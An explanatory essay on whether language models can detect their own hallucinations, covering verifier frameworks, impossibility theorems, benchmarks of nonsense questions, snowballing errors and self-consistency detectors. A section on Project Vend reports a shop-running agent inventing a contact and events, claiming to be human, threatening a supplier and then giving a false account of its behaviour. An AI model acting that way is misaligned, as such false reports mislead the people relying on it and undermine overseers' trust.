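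Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with conventional programs that follow explicit rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a success for this approach because its leaked source code centres on a 3,167-line program full of if-then rules. The code shows that the product is more than a language model, but not that those rules catch its errors. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes better evidence, a test on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A system with a rule-based planner succeeded 95 percent of the time with three blocks, against 34 percent for the best purely neural system. Marcus acknowledges that its makers built it for the purpose and calls the approach a starting point. The result may also not extend to facts such as Shearer's birthplace,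 which can't be worked out from rules the way a solution to the puzzle can.

### Subbarao Kambhampati and the external verifier

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) dispute the idea that models can check their own answers because checking is easier than answering. They argue that a language model does "approximate retrieval", producing something close to what it has seen, so the difficulty of the underlying problem should not affect how well it does. They see no reason in advance to expect a model to give useful criticism unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers.

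They propose that a language model should suggest plans and external programs should test them. Ideally these programs are "sound", meaning that they never approve a plan that breaks the rules they contain. But if a programmer has described the world wrongly in those rules, a sound program can still approve a plan that fails.

Reasoning models have since complicated this position. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, report that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of a set of block-stacking problems, compared with 35 percent for GPT-4. They attribute the improvement to training with external verifiers, which they say partly "compiles" the verifier's signal into the model. They still consider such a model only a better source of guesses, because o1-preview also produced plans for unsolvable problems and wrote elaborate justifications for those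 plans.

Their explanation also provides the best reply to the original argument. If training can build some of a verifier's judgement into a model, part of the outside checking may happen before anyone asks a question. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for judging its own answers made it about as good at producing answers as the usual training did. This is close to the training in corrections that Kambhampati had said was missing. But it doesn't provide a guarantee, so a user who needs one still has reason to want a sound external verifier.

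Kambhampati still holds his main view, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He compares a model's chain of thought to mumbling words to jog one's memory, so a model that writes "wait, let me check" may not have checked anything. He also notes that conventional software often guides and verifies the output of the best systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. When asked whether the company's model had used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to solve the unit distance problem in May 2026, he replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". The result is strong evidence that a model can get a long argument right. But OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, so outsiders can't tell how many wrong steps the model took and then caught.

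## What has been proved about detecting hallucinations?

Experiments can show that today's models miss their own errors, but not that every future model will. Several researchers have looked for theorems that hold for any model, however good. The mathematics is correct apart from one faulty example, but some of the theorems have little to do with the mistakes people encounter in practice.

### A game against an adversary

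Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether an algorithm that learns only from true statements can tell if a language model hallucinates. They start with a list of "languages". A language here is just a set of statements, namely all those that would be true if the world were a certain way. The list can be infinite, but it must be countable, which means that someone could number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. An adversary and a detector then play a game:

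1. The adversary secretly picks one language, $K$, to be the truth. The adversary also picks $G$, the set of statements that the model can produce.
2. The adversary reveals the statements in $K$ one at a time, in any order. Repeats are allowed, but every true statement must appear eventually.
3. After each statement, the detector gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates, meaning that $G$ contains something outside $K$. It can look up whether particular statements belong to $G$ or to any language on the list, but nobody tells it whether its verdicts are right.

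The detector wins if all its verdicts are correct from some point on, even if it never determines that it has reached that point. This is called detection in the limit. A list allows detection in the limit if a single detector wins for every choice of $K$, $G$ and order.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a list allows detection exactly when it allows language identification in the limit, a problem E. Mark Gold posed in 1967. In Gold's problem, a learner receives the same true statements and must eventually settle on which language is $K$.

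A detector is easy to build from a learner. The detector compares $G$ with the learner's current guess, checking more statements at each step. Once the guess is right, the detector finds any falsehood in $G$ after a finite time.

Karbasi and colleagues build a learner from a detector by treating each candidate language as if it were a model's output. A candidate that lacks some true statement is ruled out when the adversary reveals that statement. A candidate that contains all of $K$ and some falsehoods too can't be ruled out this way, but the detector will eventually report that it "hallucinates". The learner names the first candidate on the list that passes both tests.

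Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which lists allow identification. Every language $L$ on the list needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of statements from $L$ that no smaller language on the list inside $L$ fully contains. Once the whole tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess $L$ without the risk that the true language is a smaller one inside $L$.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with whole numbers. Language 1 contains the multiples of 1, language 2 the multiples of 2, and so on. If the true language is the even numbers, a model that produces multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, but a model that produces multiples of 3 does, because 3 and 9 are odd. They mistakenly say that no detector exists for this list. One does exist by their own statement of Angluin's condition, because the number $i$ on its own is a tell-tale for the multiples of $i$: any language on the list that contains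 $i$ also contains all of its multiples. A learner can guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. If the adversary reveals 12, 20 and 6, the guesses are 12, 4 and 2, and the guess stays at 2 from then on, which is correct.

The theorem still holds, because detection fails for other simple lists. Suppose the list contains the set of all positive whole numbers and, for every $n$, the set of numbers from 1 to $n$. Suppose too that the model can produce any positive whole number, so it hallucinates unless the truth is the full set. The adversary counts upwards from 1 until the detector reports no hallucination, which it must eventually do because the truth could be the full set. The adversary then repeats the last number until the detector reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do because the numbers could stop there. The adversary then resumes counting and keeps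 repeating this cycle. Every number is eventually revealed, so the truth is the full set, but the detector never settles on the right answer. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) notes that identification fails even for the regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

### How far the impossibility reaches

Karbasi and colleagues make a fair argument that their simplifications strengthen the negative result, because the detector fails even with unlimited time, unlimited computing power and only true examples. They add that the result would be the same if the examples were chosen at random instead of by an adversary. But the detector must also succeed for every language on the list, and nobody has shown that the possible states of the real world form a list that fails Angluin's condition. The game also leaves out prompts. Karbasi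 and colleagues expect their results to extend to models that answer questions, but they have not proved it.

A bigger limitation is that the verdict covers everything the model could produce, while someone reading the biography of Hedda Varnholt wants to know whether one birthday is wrong. For a single statement, a detector can win the game by calling the statement false until the adversary reveals it as true. The same method works for any finite set of statements, so the impossibility arises only when the model has infinitely many possible outputs.

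This method would be useless in practice, because it rejects every true statement that hasn't yet appeared. Theorems about detection in the limit, whether positive or negative, are therefore a poor guide to what a detector can do by a deadline. By contrast, *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025), for example, gives a practical guarantee that limits how often its detector raises a false alarm, but not how many hallucinations the detector misses.

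### What labelled errors add

In their second theorem, Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection in the limit is possible for every countable list if the adversary reveals every possible statement, including false ones, and correctly labels each as true or false.

In the proof, the detector checks each statement labelled "false" as it arrives to see whether the model can produce it. The detector reports no hallucination until it finds such a statement, and reports one from then on. Any falsehood the model can produce will eventually arrive with that label, and a model that produces only truths will never be reported. In the counting example, if the truth is the numbers from 1 to 50, the adversary must eventually reveal 51 with the label "false", and the detector then reports a hallucination.

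Karbasi and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that feedback from experts, especially labelled errors, is "fundamentally necessary". Lists that meet Angluin's condition don't need labelled errors, and the labels don't have to come from experts, since a program that multiplies could label every proposed factorisation of 8,633. The detector in the proof catches a model only after it has seen a labelled falsehood which that model can produce, so the proof doesn't show that a detector can learn from some errors to recognise others. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

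The theorem only partly supports the claim that a model needs an outside check. Someone or something that knows the truth has to label the errors, but this can happen during training. Karbasi and colleagues see their result as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model's own weights. The model could therefore learn from the labelled errors, as Kambhampati thinks reasoning models partly absorb a verifier's signal, and would need no separate module when it runs. How much this helps depends on the kind of error. Labelled mistakes in multiplication could teach a model a general method of checking, but labelled errors about other people's birthdays, however many, would not help it check Varnholt's.

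### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues prove something different in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that if a base model is bad at telling valid statements from errors, it must also produce errors. Their proof turns the model into a judge and gives it a test. Half of the test consists of valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

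$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta .$$

- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements.
- $\delta$ compares two shares, the share of the model's own output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does, and is the difference between them.

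Suppose the real text consists of the birthdays of 1,000 equally prominent people. A model has learned 800 of them, and for the other 200 it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. Each birthday it has learned gets a probability of 1/1,000, and each guess gets 1/365,000, just below the cut-off of 1/364,000. As a judge, the model wrongly rejects 200 true birthdays. They are a fifth of the valid half of the test, so it gets a tenth of the whole test wrong. About 80 percent of both its own output and the real text lies above the cut-off, so $\delta$ is zero. The inequality gives

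$$\mathrm{err}\ge 2(0.1)-\frac{1{,}000}{364{,}000}-0\approx 0.197,$$

and the model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199. The bound is so close because the model has to put the probability of the birthdays it doesn't know somewhere, and nearly all the available dates are wrong.

The term $\delta$ measures calibration by comparing the model's output with the training text, instead of comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy, as is usual. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because training would usually have already scaled all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down if that improved the model's predictions.

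Now suppose the model writes "I don't know" for the 200 people instead of guessing. It makes no errors, but it counts as badly calibrated because "I don't know" appears much more often in its output than in the training text. All of its output now lies above the cut-off, compared with 80 percent of the real text, so $\delta$ is 0.2 and the bound drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and they attribute the hallucinations that survive post-training to tests that reward guessing.

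The bound doesn't show that the errors are undetectable. The guessing model gives each birthday it has learned 365 times the probability of each guess, so a simple probability cut-off would identify every guess. A real model's probabilities separate facts from guesses much less cleanly, but the example shows that a model can be unable to avoid hallucinating and still contain the information needed to detect it.

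A model can also fail the test when it has access to the information but can't use it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". In both cases it can use only the words "out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time.

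Kalai and colleagues describe generating valid text as harder than judging it, but generation is the easier task in the game of Karbasi and colleagues. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had proved that an algorithm can eventually generate only new true statements from any countable list of infinite languages, including lists for which detection is impossible. The two results are compatible because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can restrict itself to a small, safe subset of the true statements, while a base model has to imitate the full range of its training text. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends this work to uncountable collections. For some of them, no algorithm can stop making errors, but one can bring its error rate down to zero in the limit. For others, generation is impossible no matter how high an error rate is allowed.

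### Facts that appear only once

Applying the inequality to real training data requires an estimate of how many facts the model couldn't have learned. Kalai and colleagues base theirs on the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the names in a large random sample appear exactly once, then about a fifth of further draws will be names that the sample doesn't contain.

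For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, they prove that with a probability of at least 99 percent

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta ,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by $N$, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose the training data contain 100 million mentions of birthdays, and 20 million of the people come up just once. Then $s$ is 0.2 and $m$ is 364. If $\delta$ is zero, the model must be wrong on at least about 18 percent of birthday questions, provided that the questions follow the same distribution as the training data. With only 10,000 mentions, the third term alone would be about 0.9 and the bound would be worthless.

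The bound would still hold if a model memorised every birthday in its training data, because the errors would be about people whose birthdays weren't in that data. The bound therefore doesn't imply that models can't remember a fact that appeared only once in training.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an earlier version of the bound that doesn't cover prompts or abstention. Kalai and Vempala suggest that about half of all posts about who ate what for lunch might appear only once. If so, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. They find no such statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or to invent book and article titles, since publications are usually mentioned many times. Models have often invented titles anyway, so the bound explains only some hallucinations. Kalai and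 Vempala also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, report that follow-up experiments largely support the link between facts that appear once, calibration and hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes uninformative when the training corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala avoid this with an extra assumption about how probable the facts are, and *Innovation* derives complementary lower bounds.

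### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim that every model must hallucinate, where a hallucination is any failure to reproduce the correct answer. Their argument uses a technique called diagonalisation, which starts with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions. If the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on, then every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question $n$ instead differs from the answers of all the models from 1 to $n$, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

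Any model that a computer can run therefore fails to reproduce some set of correct answers. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating, which seems to prove the strong version of the argument.

But the proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models' answers. Nothing suggests that the facts about birthdays or medals depend on models' answers in this way. There are real problems that no program can solve in every case, such as determining whether one statement follows from another in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. A model that had to answer yes or no to every such question would sometimes be wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't account for hallucinations on problems that a model can solve.

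Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof that hallucinations are inevitable and strengthen it by constructing a single set of acceptable answers for which every possible model hallucinates. They then prove that infinitely many errors can still be vanishingly rare. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and every later one incorrectly will make infinitely many errors, but a user will see one only about once in a million questions.

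Suzuki and colleagues make errors rare by having the model memorise correct answers to all the short questions. Even with 26 letters and a space, there are more than 200 trillion strings of ten characters, so nobody could train a model this way. The researchers acknowledge this and show that no method could do much better without assumptions about what language and facts are like. Their result makes diagonalisation a poor explanation of everyday errors, but it doesn't provide a way to remove them.

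The theorem of Xu and colleagues also gives less support to outside checks than it may seem to. They exempt models with access to databases, search engines and other tools, because these can supply information about the truth that the training examples don't. But a model combined with a calculator and a fixed database is still a computer program, so somebody could define a set of correct answers that contradicts the combination's answers. Xu and colleagues likewise treat a group of models as a single model. The exemption works only if the outside source depends on the truth, as the parish register does.

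### Abstention and its price

The simplest way around these theorems is to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates if the database is right, but it can't answer a great many questions.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports a theorem by Bastounis that even an idealised system that reasons consistently must hallucinate on infinitely many questions if it has no way to say "I don't know". The paper adds that current models may guess for the simpler reason that their training never rewards abstaining.

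Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer if it never answers wrongly and can abstain whenever it needs to. A consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic with addition and multiplication can prove some statements, disprove others, and do neither for the rest. Imamura uses a classical result to show that no program can always finish and say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if any answer is accepted for the rest. A program could search through all proofs until it found one that settled the statement, but for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, it would search forever. If the program always stops searching eventually, it will abstain on some statements that can be proved or disproved.

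This limit doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition alone, because a program can in principle answer every question in it. Where it does apply, it affects conventional software as well as neural networks, so a model couldn't avoid it by passing the questions to a separate theorem-proving program.

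## Do models notice when an account makes no sense?

Catching a contradiction or an absurdity takes only the text and ordinary background knowledge, which large language models have plenty of. If they miss incoherence as well as false facts, a lack of information can't be the only reason.

### Meaningless questions

BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, puts 100 plausible but meaningless questions to language models. Forty are about software, and fifteen each are about finance, law, medicine and physics. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* gives the example of a question about how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices, and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. The question doesn't contradict itself, so a reader has to know that fonts and colours don't drive earnings to see that it is absurd.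 Seeing that the night on the riverbed in Hedda Varnholt's biography is absurd also takes knowledge of how the world works.

Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every answer. "Clear pushback" means that the answer rejects the premise. "Partial challenge" means that it points out a problem but works with the premise anyway, and "accepted nonsense" means that it treats the question as valid. The judges agree about 80 percent of the time, according to Arena, a site that ranks AI models. Across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, Arena reports rates of clear pushback from 2 to 91 percent. Some of the results are:

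| Model | Developer | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | xAI | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 2% |

In May 2026 Gostev added OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model to *BullshitBench v2*. The model clearly rejected 34 of the questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

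All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model pushes back, but weaker evidence that it can tell nonsensical questions from sensible ones.

A low score doesn't prove that a model noticed nothing. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on 8,000 answers, points out that under the grading instructions, a model gets zero if it treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers anyway. When asked about "fiduciary intensity", for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave it zero. A keyword search found explicit signs of detection in about 6 percent of the answers in the "accepted nonsense" category, but it couldn't count cases where a model registered the problem without mentioning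 it. The difference hardly matters to the user, though, since someone who asks about a made-up medical concept and gets a treatment plan has bad advice either way.

Arena found that extra reasoning made several model families worse at rejecting nonsense. Arena suggests this is because reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of results, each from one model at two reasoning levels. More reasoning helped in 8 pairs, hurt in 11 and made no significant difference in 6.

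Part of the harm from reasoning may come from the grading, because the judges consider whether the answer overshadows its pushback. Reasoning tended to make models other than Claude write longer answers, which makes any pushback less prominent. But the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was only −0.38, so length accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in score changes.

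Gemini 3 Pro answered a legal question very differently with and without reasoning. It began its answer without reasoning by saying there was "zero attributable elasticity". When it used reasoning, it called the question magnificent and built an answer from psychology and signalling theory. The first answer is more informative because it suggests the model could reject the question. Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second, but a model that had noticed nothing wrong with the question could also have written it.

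Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. Their test includes questions with false premises, and asking when Varnholt won the Nobel Prize would be one.

### How one error leads to another

In 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually answered a yes-or-no question first and explained afterwards. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when the first word was wrong. They wrote three sets of 500 questions, asking whether a number was prime, whether a senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. That product is 9,685. When the researchers asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

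Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its own false claims in a new session, and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. These figures may overstate the models' ability to catch their errors, because the researchers asked them only about false claims. The right reply was usually "no", so a model that tended to say no would have scored well without checking anything.

The researchers explain that some problems, such as testing whether a large number is prime, take more steps than a model can carry out before its first word, so that word is sometimes wrong. The wrong word stays in the text, and the model has learned to continue text consistently. After "No, it is not prime", the consistent continuation is a pair of factors, even if none exist. This resembles the behaviour of the patients who added justifications for the absurd parts of a story.

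Telling the models to think step by step greatly reduced their error rates, to zero on the senators, at most 10 percent on the primes and at most 30 percent on the flights. However, in about 95 percent of the cases where GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, it built on a claim that it could separately recognise as false. Reasoning models now work through the steps by default, so they mostly avoid the failure on prime numbers. The same mechanism can still cause errors, though, because a model can commit to a mistake at any step.

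*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found a similar pattern in longer answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. An unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported too, by a factor of 1.28 in the smallest model and 2.85 in the largest. This is partly because a model knows less about some topics than others. The factors fell to 1.08 and 1.71 in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, where the model knew at least part of the topic.

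Even those figures may include something other than snowballing. A model might know about a person's career but not their childhood, and its errors about the childhood would then come in a row without causing one another. The factor can also be higher for larger models because they make fewer errors after a supported claim, so it doesn't show that they make more errors overall.

### Contradictions in stories

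Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson's old war wound two different locations. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) created similar plot holes in *Finding Flawed Fictions* to test whether models could find them. They took short stories, including fairy tales, myths and historical fiction, and used a model to pick a fact from the first act and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. People checked that each contradiction was real. The test had 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words.

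Guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4o scored 64 percent, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 about 70, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76, the same as nine undergraduates studying English. But the students mostly overlooked details, while the models often flagged errors that weren't there. For instance, they took a character's bluff for a contradiction, or magic in a fairy tale for a mistake.

A simpler program that compared every pair of sentences scored only 53 percent. Two sentences can seem to conflict when read alone but be consistent within the story, so finding a plot hole takes more than finding two sentences that seem to conflict.

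The models did much worse on stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words. The best, o1, was right 61 percent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56 percent. A story of 200 sentences has 19,900 pairs of sentences, too many for a model to write out and test one by one. The students read only the shorter stories, though, so people may find the longer ones hard too. Newer models may do better.

More reasoning had mixed effects here as well. On the shorter stories, extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. Increasing o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high raised its accuracy from 55 to 63 percent, but its score for both judging the story correctly and locating the error fell from 0.52 to 0.47. The researchers often saw reasoning models settle on a suspected plot hole that wasn't one and keep building on it, so errors can snowball during a check as well.

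Models also introduce plot holes when they write. In one fairy tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and he then chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the full story, but its summary left out the brothers, so the dragon chased the prince while asleep.

Sclar and colleagues measured how common this was by using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to detect plot holes and a second prompt to verify its findings. This detector flagged plot holes in 31 percent of the original stories and at least 45 percent of the models' summaries. In another set of stories, it flagged them in 14 percent of the originals and between 27 and 53 percent of the modern retellings. The detector was often wrong, so the increases are better evidence than the rates themselves.

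*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that models still contradicted their own facts, characters and rules in stories that can run to tens of thousands of words. The errors mostly concerned facts and time, and tended to appear around the middle of the story. They were also more common in passages where the model's probabilities were spread over more possible next tokens. The researchers also built an automated checker that quotes the conflicting passages as evidence.

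### The shopkeeper in the blue blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claudius was an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools. It chose the stock, set prices, kept notes and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its instructions stated that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, could do the physical work.

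On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with somebody called Sarah at Andon Labs. There was no such person. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

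Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It was 1 April, and the date seems to have helped end the episode. Claudius's notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, it learned there that somebody had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. It gave this explanation to the employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

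Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or exactly how it ended. Employees objected before Claudius recovered, but their earlier objection about Sarah had led only to more false claims. The correction was only partly successful, because Claudius replaced the false claim about itself with a false account of why it had made the claim. The new account made the awkward facts fit together, as the split-brain patient's remark about the chicken shed had.

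Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes no further claims by Claudius to be a person. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran the shop more successfully. But staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and a second agent, its "CEO", had been exchanging messages all night about "eternal transcendence". One message listed an "infinite pipeline" among the night's business achievements.

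Milder versions of the original problem have appeared since. In 2026, an Andon Labs agent called Luna ran a shop in San Francisco. According to AdvancedAI, Luna told NBC News that it would "come by the studio", though it has no body. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also claimed to have signed the lease and to sell tea, which the shop didn't stock. Luna used a fast, cheap Google model for speech, which may account for some of these errors. It correctly told Sherwood News in an interview that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, so there is no sign that it persistently claimed to be human, as happened in 2025.

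Agents have failed in more ordinary ways too. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna needed a reminder of its own rules before it dismissed a worker. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, when staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mona may have ordered the eggs because it didn't know enough about the kitchen, but it needed only common sense to see that canned tomatoes were wrong for fresh sandwiches. These are amusing stories selected from long runs, so they can't show how often agents make such mistakes.

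### Missing ability or trained habit?

Asking a model directly whether something is wrong helps show whether it lacks the ability to spot the error or just didn't use it. GPT-4 answered correctly when asked about the factors of 9,677, so it had the ability but didn't apply it while writing its explanation. Researchers told the models that read the longer stories to look for a contradiction, and few did much better than chance, so most of them seem to have lacked the ability at that length.

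BullshitBench doesn't separate the two, because nobody asks the model whether the question makes sense. But its results point to training. Size alone can't explain them, since DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion weights and scored 13 percent, while Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion and scored 78. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 later scored 91. The older model surely knew what fonts and earnings were. The most likely explanation for most of the jump is that Anthropic trained away a habit its models had acquired of going along with the user.

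Ashita Orbis attributes Claude's lead to Anthropic's policy of training models to correct false premises instead of pleasing the user. Training on Claude's conversations doesn't seem to be enough to reproduce that lead. Models that Anthropic says other companies trained this way averaged 0.65 points out of 2, compared with 0.66 for unrelated models.

Anthropic likewise suspects that training to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems in the second phase, because the models behaved like a friend who wants to be nice. That can't explain the blazer episode, because Claudius contradicted the employee who told it that Sarah didn't exist and kept adding to its own story overnight. This looks more like snowballing, in which a model goes along with its own earlier text. Training a model to challenge its users might not teach it to question what it has already written.

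Models can therefore detect incoherence in short passages, but those tested in 2025 still generally failed to detect it in long ones. In a new session, a model's earlier answers no longer influence it, which is one reason GPT-4 could reject factors it had given itself. But Zhang and colleagues had already picked out the claim for GPT-4 to judge, and most of the difficulty in checking a long account is finding the claim that needs judging.

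## Does a model contain signs that it is inventing an answer?

Zhang and colleagues had to pick out the doubtful claim before GPT-4 could reject it. A detector that found doubtful claims by itself would be more useful, and it wouldn't need the right answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 birthdays, the probabilities alone were enough to identify every guess. Guesses are harder to identify in real models, partly because the probabilities reflect wording as well as facts. A model that has firmly learned that Hedda Varnholt came from Graz may still divide its probability between "she was born in Graz" and "Graz was her birthplace".

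Researchers have looked for better signs by comparing a model's answers to the same question and by reading its internal activity while it answers.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model that has read a lot about the footballer Lionel Messi will give much the same facts about him every time. If it has to complete "John Smith is a", its probabilities spread over many professions and its answers differ. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this difference to test for invented claims. The model that wrote a passage writes 20 more on the same subject, and a program compares each sentence of the original with all 20. In one version, the program asks a language model whether each new passage supports the sentence, scores 0 for yes and 1 for no, and averages the scores. If 17 of 20 new biographies of Varnholt failed to support the birthday of 14 March, the date would score 0.85.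 The method needs no database and no access to the model's internals.

Manakul and colleagues tested this method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators found 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences wholly or partly wrong. Comparing passages identified the false sentences considerably better than GPT-3's token probabilities did, although the probabilities were also better than guessing.

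Farquhar and colleagues measure how far the meanings of the answers differ, which they call semantic entropy. The calculation has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times (ten in their main tests), with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Another model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group, and "Lyon" goes into another.
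3. A program computes the entropy, a standard measure of spread, from the share $p_c$ of the answers in each group $c$:

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

With ten answers, the result ranges from zero nats, if they all mean the same thing, to $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats, if they all mean different things. This version just counts answers. The full version weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well.

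Suppose somebody asks a model ten times where Varnholt studied. Six answers mean Vienna, three mean Graz and one means Innsbruck. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90 .$$

That is a fairly strong warning, even though Vienna may well be right.

Now suppose the model gives her birthday as 14 March ten times, in ten different wordings, but the parish register lists 9 November. All ten answers mean the same thing, so they go into one group with a share of 1, and since $\ln 1 = 0$, the entropy is zero. The ten false answers therefore get the best possible score. Counting wordings instead of meanings would have given an entropy of 2.30 and flagged these answers, but it would also have flagged ten wordings of the correct date.

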